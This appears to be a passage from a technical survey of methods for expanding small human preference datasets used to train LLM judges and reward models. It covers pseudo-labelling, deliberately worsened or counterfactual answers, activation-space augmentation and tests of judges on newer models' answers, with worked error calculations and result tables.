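By the same calculation, human labels that are wrong 16% of the time keep about 45% of the information in a close pair. A pseudo-label with a 20% chance of random error would therefore be worth about four-fifths of a human label, and a thousand of them would be well worth their cost.

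But a judge's errors are mostly systematic, so adding pseudo-labels doesn't average them out. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this point about language-model annotators in general. In the two-feature example, the correct value of b, the contrast between the weights on quality and length, is 0.71, but the length-favouring judge's estimate is −0.11. Suppose the team adds 3,000 similar pairs and draws their labels from that judge's probabilities. A new judge trained on all 3,300 pairs will still estimate b at about −0.11. If the team calculates the standard error as though people had supplied every label, it falls from 0.41 to 0.12, which makes the estimate look more precise even though it is just as wrong.

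### Sampling more judgments of the same pair

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, keep the existing answers and generate more judgments of them. They first fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on written reasoning. The model then judges each labelled pair several times, with different prompts, random seeds and sampling temperatures, without seeing which answer people preferred. They use the human label to sort the judgments into right and wrong, as Ye and colleagues did.

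Each judgment also gets a confidence score based on its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable its text is under the model. A threshold on this score separates confident judgments from hesitant ones, giving four levels from confidently right to confidently wrong. Each right judgment is paired with each wrong judgment of the same two answers, so two right and three wrong judgments give six training pairs. The model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, with more weight on pairs whose levels are further apart. With the suggested level values and a scaling constant of 1, a pair of confident judgments gets nearly twice the weight of a pair of hesitant ones.

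Zhao and colleagues trained separate judges on 3,000 general pairs and 3,000 medical ones. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Judge | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| Scalar, same pairs | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| GFRIEND | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

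The gains over the untrained model are large. The comparison with the scalar judge is less convincing because that judge scored below chance on two test sets, which suggests a problem with its training. In a separate test of the components, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 66.2% without the weighted loss and to 67.9% without the repeated sampling. Both results are slightly below the scalar judge's 68.5%, and a drop of nearly 18 points is surprising when only the loss weighting changed.

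The method also depends heavily on correct labels. The six training pairs all rest on one human choice, so if that label is wrong, all six reward the wrong verdict. Labelled pairs on which every sampled judgment agrees contribute nothing, and the most evenly divided ones contribute the most. With five samples, a mislabelled pair that the judge gets right four times produces four training pairs, all of which train the judge against the correct verdict. A team with a tenth as many labels should have a second rater check the labelled pairs that produce the most training pairs.

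### References set above model outputs

One shortcut for making preference pairs is to take a text from a trusted source and rank it above the model's own attempt. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (Seraj, Mohajeri and colleagues, 2024) compared this shortcut with two alternatives for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score single answers, with written feedback, as a particular reference judge would. The reference judge was GPT-4, so the results concern imitation of GPT-4 and not of a person.

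In the simple version, GPT-4's feedback was always the preferred text and the Llama model's feedback was always the rejected one. In the second version, the Llama model wrote several pieces of feedback on each answer at different temperatures, with GPT-4's feedback as a hint. Feedback that led to the same score as GPT-4's went into a preferred pool and the rest went into a rejected pool, so Llama had written both texts in every pair. The third version did the same with a smaller set of GPT-4's feedback, which the researchers chose by grouping similar texts and balancing the scores within each group.

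| Method | Pairs (maths) | Correlation (maths) | Pairs (truthfulness) | Correlation (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 0.31 | none | 0.29 |
| GPT-4's feedback above Llama's | 2,000 | 0.54 | 2,400 | 0.36 |
| Llama's own, sorted by score | 4,900 | 0.63 | 6,700 | 0.43 |
| Balanced selection | 2,300 | 0.57 | 2,200 | 0.43 |

The correlations are between the trained model's scores and GPT-4's. Sorting the model's own feedback worked better than the shortcut, but it produced more than twice as many pairs. With a similar number of pairs, it keeps its advantage on truthfulness but loses most of it on maths. However, when Seraj and colleagues compared how the models ranked answers on truthfulness, the full pool did slightly worse than the shortcut.

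The shortcut is worse still for a preference judge. If a person wrote every preferred answer and a model wrote every rejected one, authorship predicts every label. The judge can then fit the data using any habit that separates the two, such as a stock opening phrase, without assessing quality. Simple features of writing style can reveal such habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on these features, and it identified which of four people had written a short explanation 50% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. They also trained models to prefer one person's explanations over equally valid ones by others, and the models became better at imitating that person, as intended. A team that ranks references above model outputs may get the same result unintentionally.

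In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained judges on pairs that ranked a human story above a model-written one. Training often converged quickly and gave disappointing results, which they attributed to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between human and model writing. For their final dataset, they had two models continue each story, gave only one of them the human continuation as a guide, and labelled its version as preferred. Both texts in each pair therefore came from models. They checked the assumed preference on only 20 pairs.

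Authorship can influence a judge even without such pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much reward models' scores varied with the styles of particular language models. On average, style accounted for about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but with some individual models it accounted for 4% to 16%. If the team wants to use reference answers, it should have people compare them with the outputs and keep the pairs in which the output wins.

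### Paying people to label the most informative pairs

If the team can afford a few more human labels, it should choose the pairs carefully, because the information a pair gives about b is proportional to the square of the gap between its quality and length differences. In the original pairs, where the two differences correlate at 0.9, the average contribution is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If they are uncorrelated in the newer generator's answers, the average is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and 30 of its pairs are as informative about b as the original 300. If they correlate at −0.9, 16 pairs are enough.

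The team can't measure quality directly, but it can look for pairs on which its five cross-validation judges disagree, or on which its prompted baseline prefers the shorter answer and its trained judge prefers the longer one. Some of these will be close calls that people also disagree on, so a second rater is worth paying for. The team also needs to choose pairs from many prompts, because several hard pairs on one prompt may all involve the same misunderstanding.

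Raters could also compare answers to different prompts, judging how well each one serves its own prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this makes labels more accurate, because two answers by the same model to the same prompt are often too similar for raters to tell apart. Comparing across prompts tends to widen the differences in quality. In the paper's worked example, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and 84.3% when the variance in quality is ten times as large. But the method assumes that one scale of quality applies to every prompt, and *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that this may fail if the right score changes sharply from one prompt to the next. Some of the extra accuracy is also of little use to the team, because it comes from one prompt being easier to answer well than another, and the team's judge only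 has to compare answers to the same prompt.

### How the failures show in held-out results

These methods fail in different ways, and overall accuracy on the held-out pairs reveals only some of the failures. The table lists more specific signs of failure.

| Problem with the added pairs | Sign in the held-out results |
|---|---|
| The better answer comes first too often | Consistent accuracy is far below plain accuracy |
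| Shuffled pairs from the same rankings | Loss on unseen prompts rises during the first pass |
| Cross-prompt pairs teach only topic matching | Accuracy is near 100% on cross-prompt pairs but no better on pairs that share a prompt |
| Pseudo-labels with random errors | Probabilities move towards 50%, while accuracy stays level or falls slightly |
| Pseudo-labels that repeat the judge's bias | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't, and the judge still does much worse when the shorter answer is better |
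| References always beat outputs | Accuracy is near 100% on references against outputs but near 50% on two outputs from the same generator |

Biased pseudo-labels are the hardest of these problems to detect. The judge that favours longer answers shows hardly any bias on held-out pairs from the original generator, and a new judge trained on its labels would look no worse on those pairs. The 200 human-labelled pairs from the newer generator are a much better test, as long as the team hasn't used their prompts or answers to make training pairs.

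## Writing new responses whose label is known in advance

Pseudo-labels repeat the errors of the judge that supplies them, so a team may prefer to choose the label first and have a model write an answer to fit it. For example, a model can make a good answer worse by adding a factual error, so nobody has to judge which of the two is better. But the label is wrong if the model fails to make the answer worse. Even correct labels teach the judge little if all the worse answers share a feature unrelated to quality.

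### Deliberately worse answers

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) produces a worse answer by changing the question. A model answers an instruction, writes a similar instruction that asks for something else, and then gives a good answer to the second instruction. This second answer is fluent but doesn't do what the original instruction asked. A judge trained on such pairs reached 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% when the researchers asked the model for a bad answer directly.

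The full method used 20,582 reasoning prompts from public chat logs. The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote 15 judgments of each pair. Wang and colleagues trained it on one that picked the intended winner, or dropped the pair if none did. After five rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% without any human preference labels. The same procedure with about 10,000 human-labelled pairs peaked at 87.0%.

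The largest gain, from 58.9% to 84.2%, was on hard chat questions. That part of RewardBench includes pairs from LLMBar, some of which, like the training pairs, contrast a correct answer with a good answer to a different instruction. On MT-Bench, where people had compared ordinary model answers, agreement with the human choices rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The synthetic pairs also added little to human labels. One round of training on the human-labelled pairs alone gave 85.6%, and five mixtures of the two gave between 83.3% and 85.8%.

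In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to judges of answers about images. For captions and other long answers, they used an 11-billion-parameter model to change details such as numbers and colours, and tried to keep the style and length the same. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, the most common answer was labelled better than a randomly chosen different one. After four rounds, the judge's accuracy rose from 38% to 54% on one benchmark and from 50% to 54% on another. Its accuracy on safety barely improved (32% to 33%), and none of the added errors had involved safety. On one set of unusually varied photographs, its accuracy in judging correctness fell from 58% to 52%.

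In both methods, the judge helps to select its own training pairs, which can remove the pairs that would improve it most. Lin and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge picked the intended winner in both orders, so the first round used just 19% of the pairs. A judge that favours longer answers would discard many pairs in which the shorter answer is better. *Self-Taught Evaluators* is more lenient and keeps a pair if at least one of 15 judgments is right. If the judgments are independent, a pair that the judge gets right only one time in ten has a 79% chance of being kept.

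### A second answer written to order

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a model write one answer, then tell it to write a second that is better or worse in stated respects, such as the accuracy or coverage of a summary. One judge's accuracy on question answering was 68.0% with the full method, but fell to 63.7% when the instructions asked only for a "good" or "bad" answer.

The method produces fewer wrong labels, though it also causes some distribution shift. Two answers sampled normally are typical of the generator, but a model that labels them afterwards often makes mistakes, especially when each answer is better in some respects. An answer written to fit a chosen label is more likely to match it. However, it no longer comes from the generator's usual distribution g(y | x), because it also depends on the first answer and the label.

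The table gives the accuracy of one small judge, PaLM 2-XXS, on held-out pairs from three datasets, in percent.

| Training pairs | Question answering | General chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 70.3 | 90.6 | 71.5 |
| Written to order | 64.1 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| Both | 75.0 | 93.8 | 72.7 |

The ordering was the same for two other judges on all three datasets. Across the nine comparisons, adding pairs written with a label known in advance raised accuracy by 0.8 to 10.5 points. Adding pairs that a prompted model had labelled afterwards lowered accuracy in all nine, which supports the argument about wrong labels. But each dataset had about 15,000 or more original pairs, so the gains may not carry over to a team with 300 pairs.

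Shen and colleagues also compared the lengths of the two answers. The preferred answer was usually longer, by a ratio close to that in the original data, which they count in the method's favour. This similarity keeps the written pairs realistic, but pairs that reproduce the usual link between length and quality do little to help a judge distinguish quality from length.

### Pairs aimed at known biases

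Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, wrote pairs in which the worse answer has the features that judges tend to overrate. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that exploited a named bias, but found it hard to get answers that were difficult enough. Asking for a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a missing part, worked better. They also had GPT-4 answer a similar but different instruction, then paired its off-topic answer with an on-topic one from a weaker model or an existing dataset, so the worse answer was often more polished.

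They then discarded pairs that were too easy, meaning that both an ordinary trained judge and GPT-3.5 picked the right answer. This is nearly the opposite of Lin and colleagues' rule, and it keeps the pairs that expose the judge's weaknesses. This filter and a check that the bad answers really were bad together removed about 60% of the pairs, leaving 8,504.

Adding both kinds of pair to 268,000 ordinary pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on LLMBar from 63.7% to 76.3%, and its agreement with people on MT-Bench from 73.7% to 77.9%. Leaving out the off-topic answers cut accuracy on LLMBar by 14 points but hardly changed agreement on MT-Bench, while leaving out the answers with errors lowered both by three to four points.

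Park and colleagues acknowledge that a set of counter-examples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. A linear version of the two-feature example shows when this happens. Suppose the judge measures quality with an error whose variance is half that of quality itself. With unlimited ordinary pairs, in which quality and length correlate at 0.9, length gets a weight of 0.65. If the team adds an equal number of pairs with a correlation of −0.9, the weight falls to zero. If it adds twice as many of these as there are ordinary pairs, the weight becomes −0.11, and the judge penalises length. Pairs matched for length are safer because adding them can't make the weight negative. Adding as many of them as there are ordinary pairs lowers it from 0.65 to 0.41.

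Park and colleagues note that the judge may instead have improved by learning to reject GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote about 88% of the rejected answers, while various models wrote the preferred ones. They suggest that many other judges do badly because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in their training data, so a bias against its style might offset a common bias in its favour. A bias against GPT-4's style would be a serious fault in a judge meant to evaluate GPT-4.

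### Counterfactual pairs and their audit

Zangooei and colleagues use counterfactual pairs to train pointwise judges, which check one answer at a time against a criterion. The usual training data for these judges are labelled answers to different queries. Two such answers may differ in topic, length and style as well as in whether they meet the criterion, so their labels don't show which difference decides the verdict.

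For each labelled answer, one model (DeepSeek-V3.2) writes another answer to the same query that should earn the opposite label. A second model (DeepSeek-R1) then compares the two answers in both orders and accepts the pair only if it picks the intended answer each time. If the pair fails, the first model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Between 85% and 99% of the labelled answers got an accepted partner, depending on the criterion.

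Checking both orders catches verdicts that depend on position, but repeated attempts weaken the check. An auditor that guessed at random each time would accept a quarter of pairs on the first attempt, and within three attempts would accept a pair for 58% of the labelled answers.

The audit also doesn't test whether the answers match in other respects. In the paper's worked example, somebody asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives 33 words of instructions, and the counterfactual is a 48-word refusal that offers advice on personal safety. The two answers differ in length, tone and opening words as well as in label, so a judge could learn from this pair that answers beginning with a refusal are safe. A team should therefore compare length and formatting across all its accepted pairs, as well as checking the labels.

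### How much matched pairs add

In the earlier calculation, the judge scored answers by quality and length, which almost always varied together in the 300 training pairs. The contrast b between the weights on quality and length had a standard error of 0.41. Now suppose the team adds 100 pairs in which the two answers are equally long but differ in quality as much as the original pairs do.

For these pairs the length difference l is zero, so the score difference is d = (a + b) × q/√2, where a is the sum of the two weights divided by √2. The pairs therefore measure a + b. Since the original pairs already determine a well, this nearly amounts to measuring b. The original pairs contribute 300 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 6 units of information about b, and the matched pairs contribute 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. A small deduction allows for the remaining uncertainty about a:

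information about b = 6 + 10 − 10²/124 ≈ 15.2

standard error of b = 1/√15.2 ≈ 0.26

Another 100 ordinary pairs would add only 2 units and cut the error to 0.35. The team would need about 460 of them to match the 100 length-matched pairs. The table shows how the result changes with the kind of pair and its quality.

| Pairs added to the original 300 | Standard error of b |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
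| 100 ordinary pairs | 0.35 |
| 100 matched for length | 0.26 |
| 100 matched for length, 10% of them mislabelled | about 0.29 |
| 100 matched for length, with quality differences half as large | about 0.34 |
| 100 matched for quality, differing in length | 0.24 |
| 100 matched for length and 100 matched for quality | 0.19 |

With a standard error of 0.26, a sample unlucky by two standard errors would give quality a weight of 0.64 and length a weight of 0.36. Without the added pairs, quality would get 0.42 and length 0.58.

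Matched pairs are much less useful when their answers differ only slightly in quality. If the quality differences are half as large, 100 matched pairs are only slightly more useful than 100 ordinary ones. The answers in a counterfactual pair should therefore differ clearly in quality and as little as possible in everything else.

Pairs of equal quality and different length are just as useful, because they show that length alone should not change the score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train on both kinds. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them. Other pairs are labelled as ties, and their loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Some ties pair two answers with an unrelated question. In others, a model rewrites the worse answer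 to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style.

Every version with ties did better than counterfactual pairs alone. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and the version with matched content did best on a test that alters answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them.

Real answers have thousands of irrelevant features besides length. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the number of counterfactual pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes one relevant quality and no irrelevant features. A real rewriting model may change several irrelevant features at once, each in the same direction every time.

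### Joint training

Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on six criteria, including hallucination, criminal content and factual correctness. Each labelled answer gave two training rows with different written rationales, so the 792 to 1,400 pointwise rows per criterion came from only 396 to 700 labelled answers, not far from the size of the running example. The rationales were the judge's own where possible and otherwise came from the auditor. Each accepted pair also gave two rows, with the answers in opposite orders.

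The judges were tested on single answers. The table gives the average *macro-F1* over the six criteria. F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 averages it over both labels.

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs alone | 75.9 |
| Pointwise and pairwise models, trained separately and merged | 86.6 |
| Pointwise rows alone | 87.9 |
| Pointwise rows and pairs together | 90.4 |

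Pairs alone barely helped because a judge can rank every pair correctly without learning what score an answer needs to pass. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 rank two answers, but both may pass or both may fail. The pointwise labels supply the threshold, and the pairs help to show which features should count.

Merging averages the weights of the two separately trained models, so every weight moves the same fraction of the way from one model to the other. Joint training can move further in some directions than in others. Let θ_point and θ_pair be the best values of a weight for each kind of data, s the share of pointwise rows, and h the curvature of each loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as the weight leaves its best value. In the simplest case, the joint optimum is

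θ_joint = (s × h_point × θ_point + (1 − s) × h_pair × θ_pair) / (s × h_point + (1 − s) × h_pair)

Suppose pairwise and pointwise data have equal shares. In a direction that affects the criterion, the pairwise loss might curve four times as sharply as the pointwise loss, so joint training moves 80% of the way to θ_pair. In a direction that affects only style, the pairs differ little, so the pairwise loss might curve a tenth as sharply as the pointwise loss, and joint training moves only 9% of the way. An equal merge moves 50% of the way in both directions. Curvature plays the same role here as information in the two-feature example, where pairs matched for length carry no information about the weight on length.

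Joint training's lead over merging is less impressive than it looks, because every merged model tested scored below the pointwise model alone. Zangooei and colleagues found that the average score rose with the pointwise model's share of the merge, from 81.3 at 25% to 83.4 at 50% and 86.6 at 75%. The pointwise model alone scored 87.9, and joint training beat this more demanding baseline by 2.5 points.

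### How well the result holds up

The 2.5-point gain comes from a single training run for each method and criterion. The paper repeats each test ten times, but this measures only the variation in the judge's sampled output. Training with a different random seed might change the results more. The paper also reports the best of six combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each criterion. If the test items were used to choose the best combination, the trained judges' scores are all somewhat too high.

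Joint training did better on all six criteria, so chance is less likely to explain the whole gain. But the improvements varied, from 0.9 points on harmful content to 4.7 on hallucination.

One criterion, factual correctness, has a leak between training and test data. Each prompt came with a correct and an incorrect answer, and Zangooei and colleagues split the answers at random without keeping prompts together, so the correct answer to a prompt could be in the training set and the incorrect one in the test set. This may favour joint training in particular, because when the model writes an incorrect answer to pair with the correct one, it may produce something close to the incorrect answer in the test set. But leaving this criterion out only lowers the average gain from 2.5 to about 2.4 points.

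The experiment also can't show that the small differences within pairs caused the gain, because joint training used nearly twice as many rows as pointwise training and extra information from two much larger models. One control would add the newly written answers as ordinary pointwise examples with the opposite label. Another would pair each labelled answer with a very different one. If either did as well as the counterfactual pairs, the careful matching would be unnecessary.

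All the test items came from the same six source datasets as the training items, and no test used answers from a new generator. The results are therefore evidence about overfitting but not about response shift. The judges also assessed one answer at a time, whereas the team wants to compare two. The team has some reason to try the method, but it would have to measure the benefit on its own held-out pairs.

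### Changing activations instead of text

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, make new training examples without writing any text. Their method, LENS, starts with the vector of activations that a language model produces for each answer. A small network compresses the vector, adds random noise, and expands the result into a slightly different vector. LENS pairs each altered version of a preferred answer with versions of the rejected one, on the assumption that small changes don't reverse the preference. It then trains a scoring layer on both the original and altered vectors.

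Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled dialogue pairs. They used the judge to pick the best of 16 answers and scored its picks with a separate reward model. Expanding the data eightfold raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20. Writing and labelling new answers instead gave a score of at most 1.93, and generating the data took 18 times as long. With only 100 original pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. Adding noise directly to the activations, without the compressing network, had no consistent effect.

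These results are encouraging for small datasets, although the main measure comes from another reward model, not people. Altered vectors also add no new information about what people prefer. They spread each label over nearby points, which mainly limits how closely the judge can fit the data.

In a linear version of the two-feature example, adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to both features has the same average effect as the earlier penalty that pulled the weights towards zero, and gives length a weight of about 0.23. The noise makes the rare cases in which quality and length differ harder to detect, so the judge relies more on what the two features have in common. LENS learns a more selective kind of noise, so the effect may be smaller, but its training also pushes preferred and rejected answers apart, and length is one of the features that separates them in the team's data.

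### Marks left by the rewriting model

A judge can learn to recognise the model that wrote the new answers. Suppose the team's 100 length-matched pairs all rank an original answer above a damaged rewrite, and every rewrite contains a phrase that the originals lack. The judge can fit all 100 labels by penalising that phrase. Its predictions then approach certainty, so p(1 − p) approaches zero and the pairs contribute almost no information about quality or length. The standard error of b returns towards 0.41, even though training accuracy on the new pairs is perfect.

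This could also lead the judge to mark down answers from the team's newer generator for their style, if that generator belongs to the same family as the rewriting model.

Writing both better and worse versions removes the simplest form of the problem, in which a judge can predict the label by recognising the rewrite. Zangooei and colleagues start with equal numbers of answers that meet and fail each criterion, so the rewrite should be the better answer in about half the pairs. The audit can upset this balance by rejecting more pairs of one kind, so the team should count again afterwards.

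Balance doesn't remove marks that depend on the direction of the change. A model may add a cautious opening whenever it improves an answer and an overconfident claim whenever it damages one. *RMBoost* and *OffsetBias* prompt for named kinds of improvement or error, which gives the team some control over these marks. Varying the instructions helps keep any single kind of change from dominating.

*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how much a given feature affects a reward model's score, rewrites each answer twice. A model first rewrites the answer to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, cancels many of the unintended changes that any rewriting introduces. The team could build its counterfactual pairs in the same way, but these pairs would also need auditing because the second rewrite may not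 restore the original quality.

To test whether the judge has learnt such marks, the team asks the rewriting model to paraphrase one answer to each of the 75 training prompts without making it better or worse, and people check that the quality hasn't changed. A cross-validation judge that hasn't trained on the prompt then compares the paraphrase with the original. A judge with no preference for rewritten text should choose the paraphrase about half the time. With 75 pairs, a share above 61% or below 39% would be hard to attribute to chance.

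The team can test pairs made by the method in *Self-Taught Evaluators* by giving a classifier the two answers without the prompt. Both answers are good replies to some instruction, so the classifier should do little better than chance at picking the preferred one. If it gets 80% right, the answers alone reveal the label, and the judge may be relying on the same features instead of checking whether the answers follow the instruction.

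As another check, Srivastava and colleagues repeated their experiment with a smaller open model doing the rewriting in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2%, compared with 87.8% for the original version and about 81% for ordinary training, so the method doesn't depend on one particular rewriting model. But they trained a new judge on the new model's pairs, which doesn't show whether a judge learns patterns specific to one model's rewrites. To find that out, the team should train a judge on pairs from one model and test it on counterfactual pairs from another, or on a few dozen written by people.

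## Testing the judge on answers from newer models

Singh and colleagues studied the response shift that Zangooei and colleagues did not test, although they did so without using counterfactual pairs. They trained judges on answers from older models and measured how much accuracy the judges lost on newer models' answers, on new questions, and on both together.

### The shelf-life experiments

The questions came from two datasets with known correct answers. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, the four weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five strong ones were right 42% to 50% of the time. The oldest model dates from June 2024 and the newest from March 2025, so the weak and strong models are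 separated by at most nine months of progress.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't pick the winner by recognising which model wrote it. The label doesn't depend on anyone's taste because only one answer is correct.

The judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Singh and colleagues sorted written judgments into correct and incorrect, much as Ye and colleagues did, but GPT-4o wrote them. They compared three training methods: imitating the correct judgments, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and both together. DPO makes a correct judgment more probable relative to an incorrect one of the same pair:

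loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(correct)/p₀(correct)) − ln(p(incorrect)/p₀(incorrect))])

Here σ is the logistic function, p is the probability that the judge gives to a judgment, and p₀ is the probability that its starting model gave it. With a larger β, a smaller change to the model is enough to lower the loss.

Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on about 70,000 maths samples. They also trained the two Mistral models on about 10,000 multiple-choice samples. Each test set had 2,500 pairs. The table gives the DPO-trained Mistral-24B's consistent accuracy on the maths problems, in percent. "Seen" questions appeared in training, but with different answers.

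| Training answers | Seen questions, weak answers | Seen questions, strong answers | Unseen questions, weak answers | Unseen questions, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Weak | 76.6 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Strong | 73.8 | 79.1 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Weak, then strong | 78.2 | 75.5 | 66.8 | 66.1 |

### New questions cost more than new generators

The judge trained on weak answers lost 8.0 points when the questions were new and another 3.2 when the answers also came from strong generators. New questions lowered the score more than new generators did in 10 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and training method. Llama-3.1-8B trained by imitation was an exception, and lost 2.1 points from new questions and 4.2 from new generators.

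The untrained model did almost equally well on the seen and unseen questions (41.0% and 40.8%), so the unseen ones were no harder, and the 8.0-point loss came from training on particular questions. For example, the judge may have learnt the right answers to its training questions and then checked which answer matched them.

The loss on strong answers is different, because the untrained model also did worse on them, by 2.7 points. Across the nine maths combinations, trained judges lost an average of 3.6 points on strong answers, and the three untrained models lost 3.5. Much of the apparent ageing may therefore come from harder pairs, since an incorrect answer from a strong model probably contains a subtler mistake. The comparison is only rough because the untrained models start much closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

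Comparing two judges on the same pairs rules out differences in difficulty as an explanation. On unseen questions with strong answers, the judge trained on strong answers scored 69.7% and the old judge, trained on weak answers, scored 65.4%. On weak answers, the old judge scored 68.6% and the other 66.3%. Each judge did better than the other on the kind of answer it had trained on, so the old judge was out of date, by about four points on strong answers.

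### Retraining from the start

Retraining on strong answers improved accuracy on them in all 15 combinations. The gain averaged 4.1 points on maths and 2.7 on the multiple-choice questions. Imitation alone gained only 0.3 to 2.0 points.

The maths results don't support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that larger judges benefit more from new data. They write that DPO improved the 24-billion-parameter judge by 7.6 points and Ministral-8B by 4.3, but in their full results the larger judge gained only 4.4 points. The 7.6-point gain was for Ministral-8B trained with both imitation and DPO. With DPO alone, Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, at 7.0 points.

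The retrained judges remained usable on older answers, with accuracy on weak answers ranging from 3.3 points below the old judge's to 2.1 points above it. But retraining didn't reduce the judges' dependence on familiar questions. The 24-billion-parameter judge retrained with DPO scored 79.1% on strong answers to seen questions and 69.7% on those to unseen questions, a larger gap than the old judge had on weak answers.

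The training method often mattered more than the age of the data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% on unseen questions with strong answers when trained with DPO on strong answers, but 55.3% when trained with both imitation and DPO on weak answers. A team whose judge does badly on answers from a new generator should therefore check its training method before paying for new labels.

### Continuing to train the old judge

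Training an existing judge further on new answers takes less compute than training a new one. Singh and colleagues started with the three maths judges already trained with DPO on weak answers, and trained each for one more pass with DPO on strong answers. The table shows consistent accuracy on unseen questions with strong answers.

| Judge | Old judge | After continued training | Retrained from the start |
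|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Continued training gave about half the benefit of retraining from the start for Llama, none for Ministral and a sixth for Mistral-24B. Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retraining has little advantage over continued training for the two Mistral models. They seem to have misread their own chart. The values plotted for continued training (3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points) match its gain over the old judge, not its shortfall against the retrained judge, which is about four points for all three models.

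They also report that continued training narrowed the gap between weak and strong answers. The gap did narrow, but for the two Mistral models this was mainly because the judges got worse on weak answers. Mistral-24B fell from 68.6% to 66.8% on weak answers and gained only 0.7 points on strong ones. With about 2,500 test pairs, a 0.7-point change could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to continued training, since the retrained judges made three passes over the strong answers and the continued judges made only one. The results also depend on β, which is 1 in the table. With a β of 0.1, which lets the model change more, Mistral-24B fell to 62.4%, three points below the old judge. A team that updates its old judge should therefore keep a copy so that it can return to it if needed.

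### What carries over to a few hundred labels

The judges in these experiments were trained on between 10,000 and 70,000 samples with noise-free labels, yet they lost accuracy on new questions and new generators. More labels of the same kind would probably not have prevented this, because extra samples from weak generators add more weak answers, and extra answers to the same questions give the judge more chances to memorise those questions.

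High accuracy can hide a much larger gap. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two models to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong, and both reached nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers then altered the records so that the agent continued its task for longer, without changing the faulty step. The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, whereas the larger one had lost only 4.5 points from the same change before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' answers still followed where the agent's reasoning had originally stopped. Comparing answers is a different task from locating errors, but a preference judge can learn an equally fragile cue.

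The team with 300 training pairs is more likely to see effects in the same direction than of the same size. Its judge was trained on only 75 prompts and one generator, so it has had less chance than the maths judges to learn patterns that hold across prompts. It may also have learnt less that is specific to its training data. In the maths experiments, the judges trained by imitation were usually the least accurate, but they lost the least accuracy on new questions.

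It is less clear how many new pairs a refresh needs. Singh and colleagues replaced a full training set with another of the same size, so their results don't show what 50 or 100 new pairs would achieve. They also didn't train a judge from the start on old and new answers together, which is the obvious choice for a team that needs to keep its 300 old labels.

### Moving a judge between preference datasets

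For questions with one correct answer, only the prompts and answers can shift, but with human preferences the raters and their instructions can change too. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained on each dataset's own labels.

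| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

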